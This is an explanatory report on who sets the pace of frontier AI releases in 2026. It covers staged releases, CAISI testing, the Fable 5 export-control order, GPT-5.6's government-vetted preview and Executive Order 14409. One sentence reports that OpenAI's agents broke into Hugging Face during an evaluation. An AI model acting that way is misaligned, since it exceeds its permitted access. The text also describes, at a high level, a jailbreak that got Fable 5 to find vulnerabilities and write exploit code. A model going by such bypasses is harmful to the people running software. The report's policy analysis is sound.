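# Who should set the pace of frontier AI releases: companies, governments or a fixed review process

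## How frontier models are released and how releases were staged before June 2026

A frontier model is an AI model with general capabilities at or near the highest available at the time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and for most of the field's short history each company decided alone when to let outsiders use its newest model. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never before pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and promised to seek "a more sustainable approach".

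Among people who want a standing arrangement, some would leave the pace to developers, some would let the executive branch decide model by model, and others want a law that fixes the review in advance. Pre-release review means that a government body tests a model before it is widely available. Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until an authority permits it. Under default clearance, the developer may release the model if the reviewer misses its deadline. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, brings "covered frontier models" under federal review. The "federal framework" is the voluntary procedure that agencies completed under the order in August 2026 and have not published.

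### From a finished model to public use

Companies use a model well before the public sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three phases: research, in which staff train and test the model in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. The model must pass a safety review before each move to the next phase. A company that postpones a public launch therefore still faces the risks of using the model internally. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that those risks grow with capability. The company wrote that a month after its agents, during an evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

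Outside testers usually get the model while the developer is still adjusting its safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit what users can do with it. What the testers can learn depends on their level of access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three. With black-box access, testers send prompts, read the answers and get minimal background information, which may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, according to the paper. Grey-box access opens part of the system and comes with substantial information, and the paper suggests it might suit a release with a significant jump in capability. White-box access exposes the model's internals and comes with comprehensive information. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that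 the security lab Irregular measured GPT-5.6's hacking skills and that outside experts tried by hand to get around its safeguards, a practice called red teaming.

The developer can then open the model to everyone at once or choose a staged release, giving access to successively larger groups. The press also calls this a "staggered" release. The first stage is a limited preview, open only to named organisations. Organisations that can use the model before the public are called trusted partners. The developer, the government or both may choose them.

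Partners often use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model while it stays on the developer's servers. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, pointed out that this lets the developer track users and limit how often they send requests. At general availability, anyone who signs up can use the model through the API or a product such as ChatGPT. These steps overlap in practice. For example, GPT-5.6's preview already ran through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the next step was to admit more customers and add ChatGPT.

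Once developers release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, they cannot take them back. A model whose weights outsiders can download is called open-weight. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the source code, the training data and everything else. The weights probably matter most for safety, since anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and pass copies to others. Plans to stage an open-weight release can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers, intending to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman.

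### When, to whom and with which safeguards

Describing a model as "held back" tends to blur three decisions: when to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that organisations approved for the GPT-5.6 preview could use all three models in the family, as well as versions with relaxed safeguards, while everyone else had to wait some weeks. The preview therefore limited access more than a public launch would have, but let approved users do more with the models.

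OpenAI runs a similar standing programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security workers models that refuse less once they prove their identity. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes how OpenAI scaled it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software, alongside a more permissive model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. The paper places the programme between closed release, which makes misuse harder but leaves the defensive benefits dependent on the vendor's private choice of recipients, and broad release, which helps more defenders but may also make experiments cheaper for attackers.

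Different parties can make different decisions about a release. A government might approve the customers and leave the safeguards to the company, or require certain safeguards and let the company choose the release date.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would release only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, for example in fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

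OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that this schedule let OpenAI study the risks and benefits of each size before releasing the next, and gave researchers and the public time to adapt. During the same period, four research institutions studied the models under agreements with OpenAI.

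Their results, which OpenAI summarised when it released the full GPT-2 model, were mixed. Readers in a Cornell University survey rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, which suggested that releasing it would add little danger. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

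It is unclear how much the delay contributed to that. OpenAI saw no clear misuse of the smaller versions either, although they were public throughout, and it acknowledged that it could not observe every threat. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November larger language models were available from other developers. OpenAI still finished its schedule, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The digital-rights group EFF had objected to OpenAI's approach at the outset and warned against hinting at dangers without supporting evidence.

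OpenAI staged GPT-2's release by model size, and each stage put weights on the internet permanently. In 2026, a staged release usually keeps a single model on the developer's servers and gives more users access over time, so the choice of early users matters more. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, suggested that a neutral "staged release board" might choose those users, partly so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

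### Structured access and company thresholds

By 2022 researchers used the term "structured access" for letting people use a model without giving them its file. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observed that developers who share the file lose control of it, because recipients can copy it, alter it and pass it on, while developers who keep the file can set conditions on the model's use. Shevlane divided these conditions into use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from building a version without the use controls.

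Shevlane gave OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API, as an early example of structured access. He contrasted it with DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users who found the missing code online had the complete system, and the rest could not run it. Shevlane answered the objection that structured access concentrates power in technology companies by saying that other bodies could make the access decisions or governments could regulate them.

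Developers could control their models through structured access, and they tried to specify in safety frameworks when they would use that control. A safety framework is a published protocol in which a company commits to testing for severe risks and responding to what it finds. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Typically, the company names a dangerous capability, such as help with biological weapons, sets a threshold for it and tests its models against that threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must protect the weights better and add safeguards before release. All twelve frameworks covered deployment safeguards, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a deployment, and eight gave conditions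 for halting development.

OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must put sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. According to Help Net Security, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

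An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Under this scheme, OpenAI judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and therefore when a model can be released.

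### CAISI and its testing agreements

The US government's access to unreleased models developed alongside these frameworks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models and is the industry's main federal contact for testing commercial systems. The first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

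On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which helps evaluators measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

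All of this was voluntary. The agreements let officials examine a model before launch, but the announcement mentions no power to delay its release. It also includes no findings from the 40 evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them changed a release.

### Why cyber capability brought governments in

In June 2025, OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for dangerous biological capability. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards, more testing, outside experts and extra security controls. No government intervened in the launch, and the company decided when to release the models and to whom.

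Cyber capability was handled differently in the spring of 2026, partly because it improved so suddenly. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected firms. The model finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, it was the first model to complete every step of a simulated attack on a company's network, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Evaluations by the US government and academic researchers also put it well ahead of the strongest public models.

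The other difficulty is that attackers and defenders make much the same request of such a model, which is to find flaws in software. A filter that blocks searches for vulnerabilities therefore hinders the people who repair software, whereas one that blocks instructions for making a pathogen probably has little effect on most users. OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6's safeguards might block or delay some legitimate requests during the preview.

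If safeguards cannot cleanly separate defenders from attackers, the order in which they get the model matters. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this as a game in which a developer chooses a release strategy and a defender and an attacker then compete. Equal access speeds up the attacker more, because a defender has to build and test a patch while an attacker only has to weaponize the flaw. The defender's success depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities, and an early release to defenders opens a gap in their favor. Such a release was the developer's best choice in 80–95% of simulated cases. This figure should be treated with caution because its inputs came from a polling procedure that used language models, but the argument about patches does not depend on it.

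The paper adds that threshold-based safety frameworks do not cover this kind of sequencing. They specify which safeguards a model needs, but not who should get access to it first.

Officials saw that gap as a security problem. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) traces Washington's concern to the cyber capabilities of Mythos and OpenAI's own cyber models, and to the fear that criminals or hostile states would get hold of them. A source told Axios that the government intervened over GPT-5.6 because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, not because of a sudden decision to be stricter with AI companies. This account of the motive comes from one unnamed person, but it fits the White House's request for a restricted list of users.

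## How the US government held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026

In June 2026, three days after Fable 5's public launch, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off the model's foreign users, and in response the company withdrew the model altogether. Later that month, before GPT-5.6 launched, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the model. Anthropic's two newest models were still offline when OpenAI told its staff that it would comply.

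### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for defensive security work. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme.

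The US government tested Fable 5 before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations among the testers who together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. It is less clear whether officials approved the release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters they did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a weaker account from the technology news site The Information, which said the authorities raised no objection when Anthropic announced its plans. Both accounts come from unnamed sources.

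Officials apparently did set expectations for the launch. Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had described it to Anthropic as the first test case for the executive order Trump had signed a week earlier (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

### The order of 12 June

The trouble began when Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the report during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. This account comes from Fortune (2026), which cites two sources familiar with Amazon. They also said Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models, so his warning was broader than the order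 that followed.

At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called a meeting at the White House, according to The Decoder's summary of an Axios report.

Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official said that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details beyond a "national security threat". The Decoder reports that the 90-minute deadline came with the written order, which arrived more than four hours after the call. This is probably a mistake, because a source close to Anthropic also told Fox Business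 that the deadline came in the first call, and Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately. The time of the order is more certain, because Anthropic published it as 5:21 p.m.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved on the phone. A senior administration official told Fox Business that the company had shown "recklessness", had not taken a request to fix the problem seriously enough, and had said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the company never refused to fix anything. These accounts are partly compatible, because Anthropic could have refused to withdraw the model while offering to repair it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*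 (Bove, 2026) cites Politico for the claim that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

The order was an "is informed" letter, a notice under export-control law that tells one company it needs a licence for a particular product. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Axios reported that the White House sent the letter, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. Members of Congress also treated it as a Commerce action in their 18 June letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

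The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Decoder reports that they were offline by 10 p.m.

### How serious was the flaw?

The government and Anthropic never agreed on what the Amazon researchers had found. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies discovered a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic described a much smaller finding, in which the researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

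Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tried could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. If these results are right, the workaround gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. It exposed a borderline behaviour that Anthropic blocks as a precaution, because Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers refuse many requests that are probably harmless.

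Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models and the tasks, while the government published no technical case in reply. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specifics about the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. An Amazon spokesperson declined to discuss what the company had told officials.

Officials may have worried more about who would use the workaround than about what it revealed. Reuters reported, in an article carried by Dawn, that they saw a risk of the models reaching foreign military intelligence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible concern about a China-linked group but cautions that this motive rests on anonymous sources.

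Anthropic objected mainly to the precedent. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, or bypass, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour. The company wrote that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

### The talks and the return of Anthropic's models

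Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials over the next two weeks. Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that the work had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The letter waived the licence for organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic called them a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, whereas Bove counted more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government was therefore more willing to trust a short list of known users with a powerful model than to rely on the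 safeguards on a public one.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's measurement, it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its technical opinion gave little support to the original order, but only Anthropic's paraphrase of that opinion has been published.

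Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Next Web reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It promised to give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to assign technical staff to work with the evaluators, share news of significant jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research.

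The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users on 1 July. Press descriptions range from "two weeks" to "roughly three weeks".

Access to Mythos 5 took longer to restore. Lutnick's letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for it too, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove concluded that both models were available to their usual users again. However, Anthropic wrote the same day that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing partners, some of which were abroad. On 9 July Quartz still described the model as restricted to a narrow set of American organisations. The government therefore apparently kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after it lifted the licence requirement.

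### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and Altman discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It is unclear what kind of launch OpenAI was planning then. Axios reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*, Politico reported that OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model until the White House asked. Altman's post on X, quoted by SmarterX, fits Politico's account better, because he wrote that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on".

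The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House. Axios attributes this to a source familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's summary of The Information's reporting names the same two offices.

On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told employees in a question-and-answer session that GPT-5.6 would start as a limited preview because the federal government had asked for one. The Information broke the story on Thursday, citing two people familiar with the session, and Altman followed up with a memo that day. Cybersecurity News (2026) dates the session to "Wednesday, June 25", but that Wednesday was the 24th.

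Lutnick and Altman also spoke on the Wednesday. The Information reported that OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials when Lutnick called and warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off. Axios gives a milder account, in which Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Quartz reported that the two men met in person, but the Axios report it cites says only that they discussed the model.

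Lutnick had not held his own department to the same standard two weeks earlier. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the department had issued its order against Anthropic without an interagency review, and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

The unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because of GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability, but capability alone cannot explain the intervention. On Monday 22 June OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised security model that also rivalled Mythos, without much political reaction, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The likely audience might explain the difference, since OpenAI presented the cyber update as part of its work with security companies and researchers, while GPT-5.6 was heading for ChatGPT and the general public.

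### The preview of 26 June

OpenAI opened the preview on Friday 26 June. About 20 companies took part, according to Axios and to Bloomberg, as cited by Quartz. OpenAI described them only as "a small group" and did not name them. It expected to add more companies the following week and to release the model broadly within weeks.

Altman's memo and OpenAI's public announcement describe the government's role differently. According to the memo, officials would be "approving access customer by customer" throughout the preview, which gives them a decision over every customer. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that OpenAI was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording establishes only that officials knew the partners' names, and a reader could take it to mean that OpenAI chose the partners and sent the government a list.

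OpenAI gave Roytburg and Nolan a third description, in which it shared names and the government gave feedback. They also report that OpenAI said the government had to clear customers first. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI proposed the companies and officials could reject them. Nobody involved has published a list of rejected names, so it is impossible to tell whether the feedback ever changed the outcome.

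The memo is the better evidence of how Altman understood the arrangement, because he was explaining to his own staff why they could not launch. But OpenAI did not publish it, and outsiders have seen only the passages that The Information quoted. Anyone can read the full announcement, but OpenAI wrote it while it still needed the government's goodwill.

In the announcement, OpenAI also gave a reason for caution unrelated to the government. It had tested whether its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could attack the browsers Chromium and Firefox. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it had still chosen stronger safeguards and "a phased release" because of the size of the step in capability and the uncertainty left by benchmarks,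 which cannot capture every way of using a model. If that explanation is taken at face value, the phasing was partly OpenAI's own choice, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark about the open launch he had been planning.

### Testing, changes and the release of 9 July

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch (*Scoop*, 2026). Late that night, OpenAI announced that all three versions would be public on Thursday. It also said it was "expanding preview access globally now", according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

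Officials had known about GPT-5.6 for roughly six weeks by its public launch, counting the month of briefings before those 13 days. It is unknown how much of that time they spent testing it.

The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed out that the executive order rules out mandatory licensing and described any testing as voluntary. However, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI had said it received a green light from US government leadership.

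The official was probably right about the law, because no account of the GPT-5.6 case mentions a binding order like the one the Commerce Department issued to Anthropic, and OpenAI also called the arrangement voluntary. In practice, though, OpenAI had little room to refuse. It had just seen the government force its main rival's newest models off the market, and the cabinet secretary who had signed that order was now telling Altman to wait for more agencies. Altman's public comments suggest that OpenAI would have launched to everyone on 26 June if the decision had been entirely its own.

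Little is known about what OpenAI changed during those two weeks. On the day of the public launch, CNBC (2026) asked Altman whether the company had added safeguards as a result of the process, and he replied, "Yes, of course." He said that government testers would report a problem and OpenAI would either fix it or argue that the behaviour was good. He also said that the company had made "many changes", but did not name any.

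Outsiders also cannot tell how many of the changes OpenAI would have made anyway. Before the preview, it had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips to run automated attacks against its own safeguards, looking for universal jailbreaks. It had also built a system that pauses an answer in higher-risk cases while a larger model reviews the conversation. It planned to continue human testing during the preview and to use partners' feedback to reduce mistaken refusals. Some of Altman's "many changes" may have come from that work. Outsiders know considerably more about what the government obtained from the Fable 5 talks, because Anthropic described the classifier it added, gave a success rate and acknowledged the drawback for users.

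### Altman's statements from June to July

Altman at first supported the executive order. On the evening of 2 June, within hours of Trump signing it, he wrote on X that "the new EO gets the balance right" and that the United States should build the best models, keep them safe and get cyber tools to trusted defenders, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist*. The order he praised already asked companies for voluntary early access and let officials help choose the trusted partners who would get a model first.

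Altman's memo of 25 June was less enthusiastic. He called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model", said OpenAI had told the government so, and promised to look for a more sustainable one with officials and the rest of the industry. He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". IBTimes UK also reports that Altman admitted to employees that he never expected the order to let the government vet his customers one by one, but the passages that Axios and The Decoder quote from the memo don't include this.

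OpenAI's announcement the next day was more strongly worded than the memo. The company wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It presented the preview as a short-term step and the quickest route to a broad release.

Altman was more specific on X the same day. He wrote that extensive safety testing before a launch "is not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The official announcement had used the phrase "access process" to cover both the delay for testing and the government's choice of which companies got the model in the meantime. TechCentral, which carried the Reuters report, and SmarterX both quote Altman's remark.

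By 9 July Altman sounded content. He told CNBC that the process had been "very productive", praised the government's technical ability and said he had enjoyed working with Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross. He said it was good for the government to test models and look for problems "as long as the process is understandable, fair, quick". He expected the next review to go more smoothly, and he hoped that future regulation would be light, apply globally and not obstruct smaller companies.

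His position changed less than his tone. He supported pre-release testing in all of his public comments, and his complaint was about one feature of the preview, which had ended by the time he spoke to CNBC. In the interview, he did not repeat that complaint, and he did not say how many days would count as quick or who should choose the first customers if the government asks for another limited preview.

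## The federal review framework under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set a deadline for federal agencies to design a standing procedure for reviewing frontier AI models. The agencies had about three weeks left when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. The White House says officials finished on time, but it has not published the procedure. Outsiders know about it only from the order and from people who attended briefings in August.

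### The text of the order

Most of the order is about defending computer systems (full text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). Section 2 directed agencies to strengthen federal networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. It also created a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and patch software flaws together.

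Section 3, which deals with releases, gave three departments 60 days to design a review: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the Commerce Secretary (acting through the director of NIST).

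The order does not mention CAISI, the part of NIST that already had testing agreements with five developers. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about the omission, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a White House directive, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, that curbed CAISI the same week Anthropic launched Fable 5. CAISI still tested GPT-5.6 a few weeks later, so it kept a role in practice.

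Section 3(a) calls for a classified process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. It mentions no other capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order's definition.

The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase is ambiguous, but grammatically it refers to setting the threshold, which would leave open who applies it to a particular model. Section 3(b) lets a developer ask "the Federal Government" whether its model is covered, without naming an official. The ambiguity may matter little in practice, because whoever sets a secret threshold is well placed to apply it.

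It is also unclear how much developers will see of the benchmark. The order allows officials to share assessments with them "as appropriate". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process "against which industry may assess their models". Companies would almost certainly need to know something about the tests to do that.

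Under the voluntary framework in section 3(b), developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They can also "collaborate" with officials to select the trusted partners who get the model early. That wording gives neither side final authority, so it would not have settled the confusion over who chose GPT-5.6's first customers.

Under section 3(c), section 3 cannot be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection, because it covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under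 the order if a review took longer than 30 days.

The order also does not provide for a decision at the end of the review. Officials get access to the model, but the order does not direct them to approve it, reject it or publish their findings. A developer could cooperate for 30 days, hear serious objections and still release the model without breaching the order. Default clearance is therefore unnecessary, because the order does not formally require clearance. In practice, a company might find officials harder to ignore, as with GPT-5.6.

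### When the 30 days run

News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* both do this, and the JURIST report also leaves out the words "up to".

The order sets a different endpoint for government access. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted ...". The official version in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the same wording. That access therefore comes before the limited preview. The word "other" also suggests that the government is itself a trusted partner and gets access first.

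The order sets no length for the partner stage that follows, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days after officials first get a model. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 before the framework existed, but under the order's wording, the month of briefings before the preview would have counted towards the 30 days, while the 13 days of testing and changes that followed would not.

The order does not cover a developer that skips the partner stage and releases directly to the public. In that case the press reading is probably the sensible one, because the public release would be the first outside the government. The unpublished framework may also define the period differently from the order.

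### How 90 days became 30

An earlier version of the order would have given the government more time. A May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* adds that industry representatives argued the longer period would slow product releases.

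Trump had been expected to sign the order in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting leading AI executives. The version he signed on 2 June included the shorter window. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the change "the AI industry's latest victory" in its campaign against heavier oversight.

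Much of this history comes from Politico, which published a leaked draft on 22 May. BGR and Semafor agree on the 90 days, but they may not be independent of each other or of Politico. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. That is compatible with the other accounts, since changing 90 days to 30 alters very little of the text. The evidence for both figures is good, but the evidence that lobbying caused the change is weaker. It is mainly that companies asked for a shorter period and then got one, though not as short as some had wanted.

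BGR identifies one other notable change, the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials the three departments had to consult. This gave Lutnick a formal role in designing the framework shortly before he became the main official in both the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases.

### What is known about the unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had met its deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the document with industry staff the next day. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies involved.

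Reports differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. In Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, people familiar with the plans said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* later reported that officials had shared a draft and industry had sent back edits. Both could be right if only some companies saw the draft, or if Semafor's sources meant the final version.

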